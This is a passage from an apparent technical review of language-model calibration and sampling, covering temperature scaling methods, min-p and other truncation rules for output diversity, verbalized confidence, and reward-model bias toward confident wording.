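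This limit matters less when post-training leaves discrimination mostly intact, as it did in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026). On trivia questions, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and differed mainly in overall confidence. However, discrimination varied by subject and was always worst for science and technology, which an ECE calculated over all the questions would not show.

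### A temperature for each token

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single temperature with one extra transformer layer that predicts a temperature for each token. The layer uses the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its scores, so it can soften some predictions more than others. Each prediction still has only one temperature, so the most likely token stays the same.

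They trained the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a general set of instructions and responses. The loss rewards confidence in the model's top token when that token is right, and otherwise pushes the prediction towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They tested the models on MMLU, on TruthfulQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. The results below are for two chat models from Meta.

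| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before | One temperature | Per-token temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 47.4% | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 59.2% | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 32.2% | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 53.2% | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 67.9% | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama 2 13B, TruthfulQA | 36.8% | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

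The method needs no labelled questions from the test subjects and adds only one layer of computation. But the comparison puts the single temperature at a disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues fitted it to the same general text with ordinary log loss. Most tokens in such text don't answer questions, so the best temperature for them may be wrong for exam questions. The special loss also accounts for much of the gain. When they trained the per-token layer with two standard losses instead, the 7B model's ECE on MMLU was 0.149 and 0.226, compared with 0.125 for the special loss.

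On TriviaQA, the 13B model's Brier score was 0.200 before correction, 0.185 with one temperature and 0.200 with per-token temperatures. Per-token temperatures gave the lowest ECE of the three, so they must have made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Using the base model instead of labels

Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine, where experts have to write the answers. If the base model is well calibrated, its probabilities might replace the labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, gave unlabelled questions to both the base and the tuned model and chose the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

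Fitting the temperature on every question makes the tuned model underconfident. Suppose that, on a question with two options, the tuned model gives B a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.3. No temperature can take the tuned model's probability for B below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature. A few such questions can push the fitted temperature much too high. The base model's low probability for B is also a poor guide to how confident the tuned model should be, since the tuned model may have changed its answer because it learned something. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option, a method they call DACA.

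On MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, DACA reduced the average ECE of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with labels reduced it only to 0.097, probably because there were few labelled questions per subject. The base model can come from a different developer than the tuned model. With Gemma's base model as the reference, DACA reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070 on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. DACA still needs the tuned model's option probabilities.

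They also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive training stages on MedMCQA, which bears on the warning about heavier training.

| Training | ECE before | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.252 | 0.060 |

DPO considerably increased the overconfidence present after SFT, and reinforcement learning added almost none. The calibration error left after temperature scaling grew slightly with each stage, but a single temperature still removed most of the miscalibration.

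DACA discards every question on which the models disagree. A follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), introduced Dual-Align, which uses those questions too. Dual-Align applies each model's output step to its intermediate layers to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. When the two models agree on the final answer, their probabilities stay similar through nearly all the layers, and the tuned model only becomes more confident at the end. When they disagree, their probabilities usually diverge sharply at one point.

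Dual-Align then measures how evenly the support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers from that point on. It looks for a temperature that brings both this measure and the final probabilities close to the base model's, giving the measure more weight on questions where the separation is sharper. The results on MMLU were as follows.

| Model | ECE before | DACA | Dual-Align | One temperature, with labels |
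|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Accuracy stays the same in every column because all three methods use a single temperature and differ only in how they choose it. Dual-Align therefore also fails to account for differences between subjects, and labelled questions remain the better choice where they exist. Dual-Align's advantage over DACA was much smaller for the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, where its ECE was 0.094 against DACA's 0.103 for 7B and 0.092 against 0.110 for 32B.

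Unlike DACA, Dual-Align compares the internal layers of both models, so it needs their weights. Both methods also assume that the base model is well calibrated on the questions being asked. Kadavath and colleagues found that even large base models became noticeably worse calibrated when "none of the above" replaced one of the answer options.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

A temperature can't improve a model's answers or treat one subject differently from another. Further training can do both, but it takes more compute. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-tuned models to predict the letter of the right answer, using 3,000 labelled questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions). They minimised the same log loss used to fit a temperature, but adjusted a small set of added weights instead.

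In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added a calibration term to the loss. Before each round of training, the algorithm sorts the questions into bins by confidence and calculates the accuracy in each bin. The calibration term then pulls the confidence in each bin towards that accuracy. The table gives results on 2,000 new questions from the same three sources.

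| Model | ECE before | One temperature | Fine-tuned | Second version | Accuracy before | Fine-tuned | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

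The first version improved both calibration and accuracy, and it seems to have kept most of what preference tuning had achieved. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to the original's between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. The second version's large gains in accuracy were mostly limited to the training sources. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, its accuracy was within about a point of the first version's.

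Xiao and colleagues explain the two outcomes with an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. They place most preference-tuned models below this threshold, where a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, perfect calibration is impossible by definition, and training has to trade accuracy against calibration.

The idea is hard to use in practice, because nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a given model. It also applies less generally to calibration than it seems to, because high accuracy doesn't by itself rule out a zero ECE. Giving every answer the model's overall accuracy as its confidence brings the ECE to zero, however accurate the model is. The trade-off seen in the experiments may come from this kind of training.

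The fine-tuning results have also proved fragile. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to the same four models with a similar mix of questions, and the ECE was about 0.24 for all of them. Four of the researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. The later study used a learning rate 20 times as high. Accuracy also rose more than in the first study's first version, which suggests the models had trained for too long or too hard. A developer who tries this method will probably need to spend time on the settings.

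### Transfer to new questions

Kadavath and colleagues used one temperature for three evaluations, but later tests of whether temperatures transfer between datasets gave mixed results. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on their three question sets and applied them to ARC-Challenge. ECE fell for all four models, from 0.121 to 0.068 for Llama 3.1 Tulu and from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna, but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for OLMo 2 and from 0.132 to 0.099 for Mistral.

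Jin and colleagues tested temperature scaling in a harder setting. They fitted one temperature on exam questions like those used for evaluation and another on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. They also used Alpaca to train their own method, CALM, which they designed to transfer better.

CALM works on two levels. The lower level trains the model's weights to minimise log loss on labelled data. The upper level gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset, and adjusts them to make predictions on other, unlabelled inputs as uncertain as possible. Maximising uncertainty alone would ruin the model, so each update must also keep the weights close to the values that minimise the lower level's loss. Solving this exactly would take far too much computation, so CALM approximates it by taking 20 training steps on a copy of the model before each update.

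| Model | ECE before | Temperature from exam questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM from Alpaca | CALM's change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 (T = 2.18) | 0.251 (T = 0.53) | 0.105 | −2.4 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 (T = 1.42) | 0.095 (T = 0.85) | 0.038 | +0.3 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 (T = 1.98) | 0.061 (T = 1.48) | 0.088 | −0.8 points |
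| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 (T = 6.44) | 0.274 (T = 2.00) | 0.082 | −8.2 points |

A single temperature fitted on suitable questions worked very well, even for Mistral, which needed a value far above 2.5. The temperatures fitted on Alpaca were all lower. Those for Llama and Vicuna were below 1, which sharpened predictions that were already overconfident. Requiring T to be at least 1 would have prevented this, but it wouldn't have given the right value.

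CALM beat the Alpaca temperature on three of the four models, but its largest improvement came with an 8-point loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues chose the CALM settings with the lowest ECE and allowed accuracy to fall to 80% of its original level, which makes such losses more likely. The results for Llama and Mistral varied a lot between training runs. Over three runs, Mistral's mean ECE was 0.149, with a standard deviation of 0.121. The Llama model also lost an average of 5.8 points on five standard benchmarks of language ability.

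CALM took about two hours on one data-centre GPU, while fitting a temperature took less than a minute. When both could use exam questions, the temperature gave a lower ECE on every model. Fitting a temperature on a few hundred labelled questions from the intended subject is therefore probably better than training a more elaborate method on other data.

### Free-form answers

When a model writes out an answer, no single token's probability measures its confidence in that answer. "Shylock" and "He serves Shylock" are the same answer to a question about a Shakespeare play, but the model divides its probability between them and any other wording of that answer. Xie and colleagues averaged the response's token probabilities, which mixes confidence in the answer with confidence in the phrasing.

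Another approach turns the written answer into a multiple-choice question. The model first answers, then sees its answer again with the options "true" and "false", and the probability it assigns to "true" serves as its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that base models did this poorly without examples, often giving probabilities near 50%, and that a few examples in the prompt improved their calibration. A temperature can then correct the true-or-false probabilities without changing the answer. Using DACA in this way, Luo and colleagues reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B on TruthfulQA from 0.310 to 0.052. The approach requires a second call to the model for each answer.

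Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer's meaning directly by sampling. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, sampled several answers to each question and used a second model to group answers with the same meaning. If seven of ten answers name Shylock in some form, the simplest measure gives that answer a confidence of 0.7. The team tested seven such measures on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions with short answers.

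A single temperature, refitted for each dataset, improved calibration and discrimination. It did better than the fixed temperatures used in earlier studies and the per-token method of Xie and colleagues. Lamb and colleagues argue that per-token temperatures end up fitted to filler words, which are common and carry little meaning. The two studies disagree about which method is better, but they fitted the single temperature on very different text. The single temperature did poorly when fitted on long general responses and well when fitted on short answers like those in the test. The transfer experiments showed a similar pattern.

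Here the temperature also changes which answers the model samples, so accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. This method also uses more tokens, since every question needs about ten answers instead of one.

Jin and colleagues used a similar measure, with 20 samples per question, to test CALM on written answers. They trained it on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and things, and tested it on 300 questions from TriviaQA. The average ECE over the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067. They did not compare CALM with rescaling by a single temperature in this test. With so few questions, the smaller differences may be noise.

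Before correction, Mistral's ECE was 0.335 on the multiple-choice exams but only 0.074 on the written trivia answers. The questions and the measure of confidence both differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model that is badly overconfident when choosing a letter may be much less so across the answers it writes, and a temperature fitted to the letters could then overcorrect its confidence in the written answers.

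## Raising the temperature to vary the text

Raising the temperature during generation is the most familiar way to get more varied text. It adds no tokens to a response and needs no labelled data or access to the model's weights, but it works much less well for diversity than for correcting confidence. Correcting confidence on a multiple-choice question rescales the probabilities of a few options once, whereas changing the temperature during generation rescales the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every token.

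### One setting for every token

Some positions in a text allow many continuations and others allow only one or two. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) shows what a temperature of 3 does to each kind. Its example of the first is a fantasy story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", and its example of the second is a definition of a rainbow that breaks off just before the word "light".

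| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Story: "was" | 70.3% | 11.9% |
| Story: "lasted" | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| Story: all tokens outside the six listed | 5.8% | 65.3% |
| Rainbow: "light" | 98.3% | 34.4% |
| Rainbow: "sunlight" | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| Rainbow: all tokens outside the six listed | 0.1% | 45.8% |

The story has more ways to continue, but the definition is now wrong about half the time. These errors occur because there are so many unlikely tokens. Suppose one acceptable token has a probability of 99.9% and a thousand unacceptable ones share the other 0.1%. A temperature of 1.5 raises their combined share to about 9%. Over ten such positions, the chance of avoiding every bad token falls from 99% to 39%, and a page of text has hundreds of positions.

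Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved a limit of this kind in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They define validity as the total probability of acceptable responses, and diversity as the effective number of acceptable responses (e raised to the entropy) divided by the number that exist. Their theorem generously assumes that acceptable tokens always rank first, with probabilities that fall geometrically by rank. Even so, as validity approaches 1, the upper limit on diversity approaches (1/2)^m, where m is the number of positions with a real choice. With ten such positions, this limit is about a thousandth.

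They also calculated exact probabilities for Olmo 3 7B Instruct when it had to produce random strings of two, three or four digits. The longer the string, the more diversity the model lost at a given level of validity.

### The 14-nat gap

Temperature can fail even when the answer is a single token. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. The raw scores of its top two options differed by more than 14 nats on some targets. (A gap in nats is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to 1.)

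A temperature of T divides the 14-nat gap by T. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85 nats, so T would have to be about 16.5. The interface allows a maximum of 2, which leaves a gap of 7 nats, and B would appear about once in 1,100 calls. No finite temperature can produce a 50/50 split, because that requires a gap of zero.

A higher temperature limit wouldn't help on its own. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each score 30 nats below A. At a temperature of 16.5, each would be about 16% as likely as A, and together about 16,000 times as likely. The model would almost never answer A or B unless the developer blocked all other tokens.

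But the gap depends heavily on the model. On the same 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls. If it chose only between the two letters, a temperature of about 1.4 would lower that share to 70%.

Jang and colleagues also tried higher temperatures when GPT-4o answered 13 survey questions as people of different backgrounds. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the total variation distance from real respondents' answers only from 0.479 to 0.463, about 15% of the reduction they got by rewording the questions and reordering the options.

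### Coverage of acceptable text

Entropy rises with temperature whether the new text is good or not. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) used two measures to distinguish these cases. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the outputs cover.

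One study analysed an artificial model with two flaws. At one position it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at another it gives unacceptable tokens a little too much. Raising the temperature reduces the first flaw but worsens the second, so recall typically rises to a peak and then falls below its starting value. At high temperatures, the maximum possible precision and recall are lower when a smaller share of the vocabulary is acceptable. The study estimated that 90% of the next-token probability falls on about 0.03% of the vocabulary in contest programming and about 4% in stories.

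A model trained on two-digit multiplication followed this curve, and its recall eventually dropped to zero. On stories and contest programs, recall improved little or not at all before it fell. For the programs, recall meant the share of problems that Llama 3.1 models solved in 100 attempts minus the share they solved in one. Even a user who can test every program therefore shouldn't expect much from raising the temperature.

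Verine and colleagues propose training for coverage, then lowering the temperature if precision matters more. One of their losses gives extra weight to training tokens to which the model assigns low probability. On short Python problems, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way had a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.50 at a temperature of 1. With ordinary training, the same model reached its best recall, 0.47, at a temperature of 1.6, where its precision was 0.20. The gain is small for a method that requires retraining, and they found their losses less stable than the ordinary one.

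### Wording, content and quality

Sampling settings seem to affect wording more than content. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the Olmo 3 base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, embedding diversity fell 11%, a measure based on distinct n-grams fell 18%, and one based on contradiction and entailment fell only 3%. They also changed top-p (explained below), so temperature isn't responsible for the whole difference.

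*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that in conversations between several models, meaning generally moved furthest at intermediate temperatures and less at both zero and the highest setting.

Raising the temperature has mostly had small effects in story-writing experiments. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence. *Recipes for Creativity* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the only significant difference was lower originality at 0.5. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B at 1.2 produced much less varied stories than a version trained for diversity at 0.8.

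*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to raising the temperature, since diversity kept rising up to a temperature of 2.0. But models reached about the same diversity at 1.0 when they reasoned in a mixture of languages.

The temperature at which quality starts to fall varies with the model and the task. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that vocabulary was about as varied as human writers' at a temperature of 1.0, and that the text became nonsense between 1.1 and 1.3. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), a temperature of 1.5 lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score from a judge model by 0.81 points out of 10. Voting over several varied answers was meant to make up for this, but it added only 0.17 points, which is within the margin of error.

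A temperature that gives the right amount of variety may still give the wrong kind. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model matched the entropy of its training data at a temperature of about 1.9, but its outputs still didn't match the data's distribution. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, even a temperature applied to whole responses would keep them in the same order of probability. A response that was wrongly the most probable would therefore remain so.

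### Discarding unlikely tokens

Truncation rules are meant to make high temperatures safe by removing the least likely tokens before each draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. All three then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

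In the rainbow example at a temperature of 3, a top-p of 0.9 keeps 90% of the flattened distribution, so the probability of "light" rises only from 34.4% to 38.2%. A min-p of 0.1 sets the threshold at a tenth of the top token's probability, or about 3.4%. Only "light" and "sunlight" meet it, and their probabilities after rescaling are 80.9% and 19.1%. In the story, the top token is much less likely, so the threshold drops to about 1.2% and many continuations remain.

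The result also depends on whether the software applies min-p before or after the temperature. If it applied the same min-p first, the only candidates left would be "light" in the definition and "was" and "lasted" in the story.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the accuracy of Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the grade-school maths set.

| Sampling rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
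| Temperature only | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% | 0% |

Min-p delays the collapse, but the model still loses two-fifths of its correct answers when the temperature rises from 1.0 to 1.5. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p kept accuracy between 24.6% and 29.2% at every temperature, while accuracy under plain sampling fell to 0.9%. However, the questions have four options, so even min-p's best score was only 4.2 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

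Fifty-four people also rated sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, each on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores below are in that order and are for the looser truncation settings.

| Sampling rule | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 6.83 / 7.43 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.11 / 7.49 |
| Min-p of 0.05 | 8.02 / 7.74 | 7.98 / 7.96 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

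Min-p has the highest scores at each temperature, but mostly by small margins. Readers rated the min-p stories lower in quality and slightly less diverse at temperature 3 than at temperature 1. All readers rated the same three stories for each setting, so a difference of a few tenths may reflect those particular stories.

### The dispute over min-p

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it doesn't show any advantage for min-p. The first version of the human study had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests of min-p against the other two rules at the looser settings. Five were significant before correction for multiple comparisons. The only one still significant afterwards showed better quality for min-p than for plain sampling at a temperature of 3. Nguyen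 and colleagues ran a second human study in response. Min-p did better than the alternatives in some conditions of that study, but only where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested nine models on GSM8K, in base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures. When they tuned each sampling rule's settings equally, min-p's best accuracy was generally no higher than that of the other rules.

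The two sides are partly answering different questions. Min-p protects a model whose temperature is already high, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest this. They object that a user could get better results by lowering the temperature. But the GSM8K test can't settle whether min-p helps with diversity, because it measures the highest accuracy, which tends to come at low temperatures, where the sampling rules hardly differ.

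In a more relevant comparison, Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for the settings of each rule that gave the most diversity while keeping validity at 80% or higher. Embedding diversity was 0.25 for plain sampling and top-p, 0.29 for min-p and 0.33 for top-k. The standard deviations were above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain. A filter that used a judge model's labels to keep only acceptable tokens reached 0.40, even though it acted on just the first two tokens. Rules based on rank can't reliably keep only acceptable tokens, because these sit far down the list, mixed in with unacceptable ones.

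*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 61.2% of response pairs to the same open-ended prompt still had an embedding similarity above 0.8 under min-p, and concluded that the remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that the result may only show that min-p doesn't add diversity, since changing the prompt did increase it. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas score above 0.8, so some of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

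### When a higher temperature is enough

Text is easiest to vary when the model is running at a temperature below 1. In the detectability study, text generated at 0.5 to 0.7 had a less varied vocabulary than human writing, and returning to 1.0 removed most of that difference at little risk. Tasks that need high accuracy are an exception, as Mistral's maths scores show.

Raising the temperature also suits short answers, because errors have few words over which to accumulate. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models gave more varied one-word associations at higher temperatures, though the words also became less typical of what people say. The gap between the model's top options still has to be small enough for the available temperature range to overcome.

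A list of acceptable answers helps further. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random US state, a cutoff that always kept the right number of tokens achieved full validity and full diversity. A developer who can restrict the output to a list can therefore raise the temperature freely. This is useful when the model's preferences should still affect the choice, but if every answer on the list is equally good, an ordinary random number generator would work better.

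For longer text, a modest increase in temperature can add some variety if the user can easily discard failures. If 80% of responses are valid, getting a usable one takes 1.25 attempts on average. Nguyen and colleagues also mention that high temperatures might make it easier to get around safety training, although they knew of no such cases. A higher temperature can also be combined with a change to the weights. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), restoring some of a tuned model's original layers still increased diversity at a temperature of 1.5.

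## Asking the model to state its confidence

Anyone who can send a model a prompt can ask how confident it is, whereas temperature scaling requires the model's option probabilities. Asking takes only a few extra tokens and works for written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. But the stated confidence is generated text like the rest of the reply, so post-training can distort it too.

### Ways of asking

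A prompt might read, "Which planet has the shortest day? Give your best guess and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is right." A program splits the reply into an answer and a number and checks the answer against a key. The reply "Jupiter, 85" is correct and has a Brier score of (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. A wrong answer with the same confidence would score 0.85² = 0.7225.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several versions of this prompt. A one-step prompt asks for the answer and the probability together, while a two-step prompt asks for the probability only after the model has answered. Another version asks for several guesses with a probability for each, and the program keeps the most probable guess. If the model gives Jupiter 60%, Saturn 25% and two other planets the rest, its confidence in Jupiter is 0.6. (A similar prompt can ask for several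 creative responses with probabilities, but there the aim is variety.)

The model can also choose a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted these phrases to numbers using either a survey of how 123 people interpreted them or a measure of how often answers with each phrase were right on labelled questions.

A user can also ignore what the model says about itself and measure the agreement between repeated samples, as Lamb and colleagues did.

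### Stated confidence against agreement between samples

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Many chat models didn't provide token probabilities, so for comparison the researchers estimated them from the agreement between ten samples. The ECEs below are for sample agreement, one guess with a stated probability, and four guesses with stated probabilities, in that order.

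| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
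| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these values aren't comparable with those from other studies.

Asking for one guess lowered the ECE in 12 of the 15 cases, but outside TriviaQA the improvement was often small. Asking for four guesses lowered it in 14 cases and did far more on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking for several guesses also helps because the probabilities of competing answers can't add up to more than 1, so a model that gives some probability to Saturn has less left for Jupiter.

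The wording of the prompt also mattered. With one guess, ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.068 for the one-step prompt and 0.131 for the two-step prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering didn't help. Confidence phrases worked about as well as numbers, and much better once their numerical values were set using labelled questions, which reduced GPT-4's ECE on SciQ from 0.148 to 0.028. Temperature scaling, which also needs labels, reduced ChatGPT's ECE for one guess on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084 when fitted on a fifth of the questions.

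Compared with agreement among ten samples, stated confidence improved Llama 2 70B Chat's ECE but often ranked its answers less well. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by letting a model answer only the questions it was most confident about, and averaging its accuracy over every cut-off. On TriviaQA, Llama's score fell from 0.865 with agreement to 0.793 with one stated guess and 0.816 with four. On SciQ it fell from 0.707 to 0.648 with either prompt, although on TruthfulQA it rose. Agreement would therefore have been better for picking out Llama's most doubtful trivia answers for a human to check. Claude 1 showed a similar loss on TriviaQA and SciQ, while GPT-4's ranking hardly changed on either.

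### Reward models and confident wording

Preference tuning can undermine this remedy if the reward model gives higher scores to confident replies. Leng, Huang and colleagues tested for this bias in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) using RewardBench, whose prompts each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10, then attached random confidence scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

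The scores were random, so they gave no information about quality. When both candidates were the same response, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if that response was the worse one in its original pair. When the better response had the low score and the worse response had the high score, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

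Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a related bias in how a reward model scores verbal expressions of confidence. They gave a reward model from the OpenAssistant project 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities, with 30 different openings for the answers. Plain openings had an average reward of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. Under the standard preference formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would be preferred 99.7% of the time.

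Human raters penalized hedging much less. In the datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, and they had no preference for emphatic wording. The reward model therefore seems to have amplified a mild dislike of doubt. The test may overstate this effect, since the responses were only the openings of answers. Some of the dislike may also be reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models to express their certainty on MMLU questions, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of emphatic ones.

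Readers can take an answer without hedges as a confident one. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. In another experiment, participants who saw five confidently wrong answers among the first 20 questions made the right decision in 86% of the later rounds, even though the assistant's wording was reliable by then. The figure was 98% for a group that had started with five needlessly hesitant answers.

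### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for preference tuning. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It makes two copies of each response in a pair, one stating high confidence and one stating low confidence, then trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one.

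The second, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and changes how training uses its output. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, calculates the reward r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average r̄ of past rewards. The final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply's reward is 1 point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For a reply 1 point below average, the signs are reversed. Neither correction needs an answer key, because the preference judgements stand in for correctness.

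The results below are ECEs for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. "PPO with requests" means ordinary PPO with a request for confidence added to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
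| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

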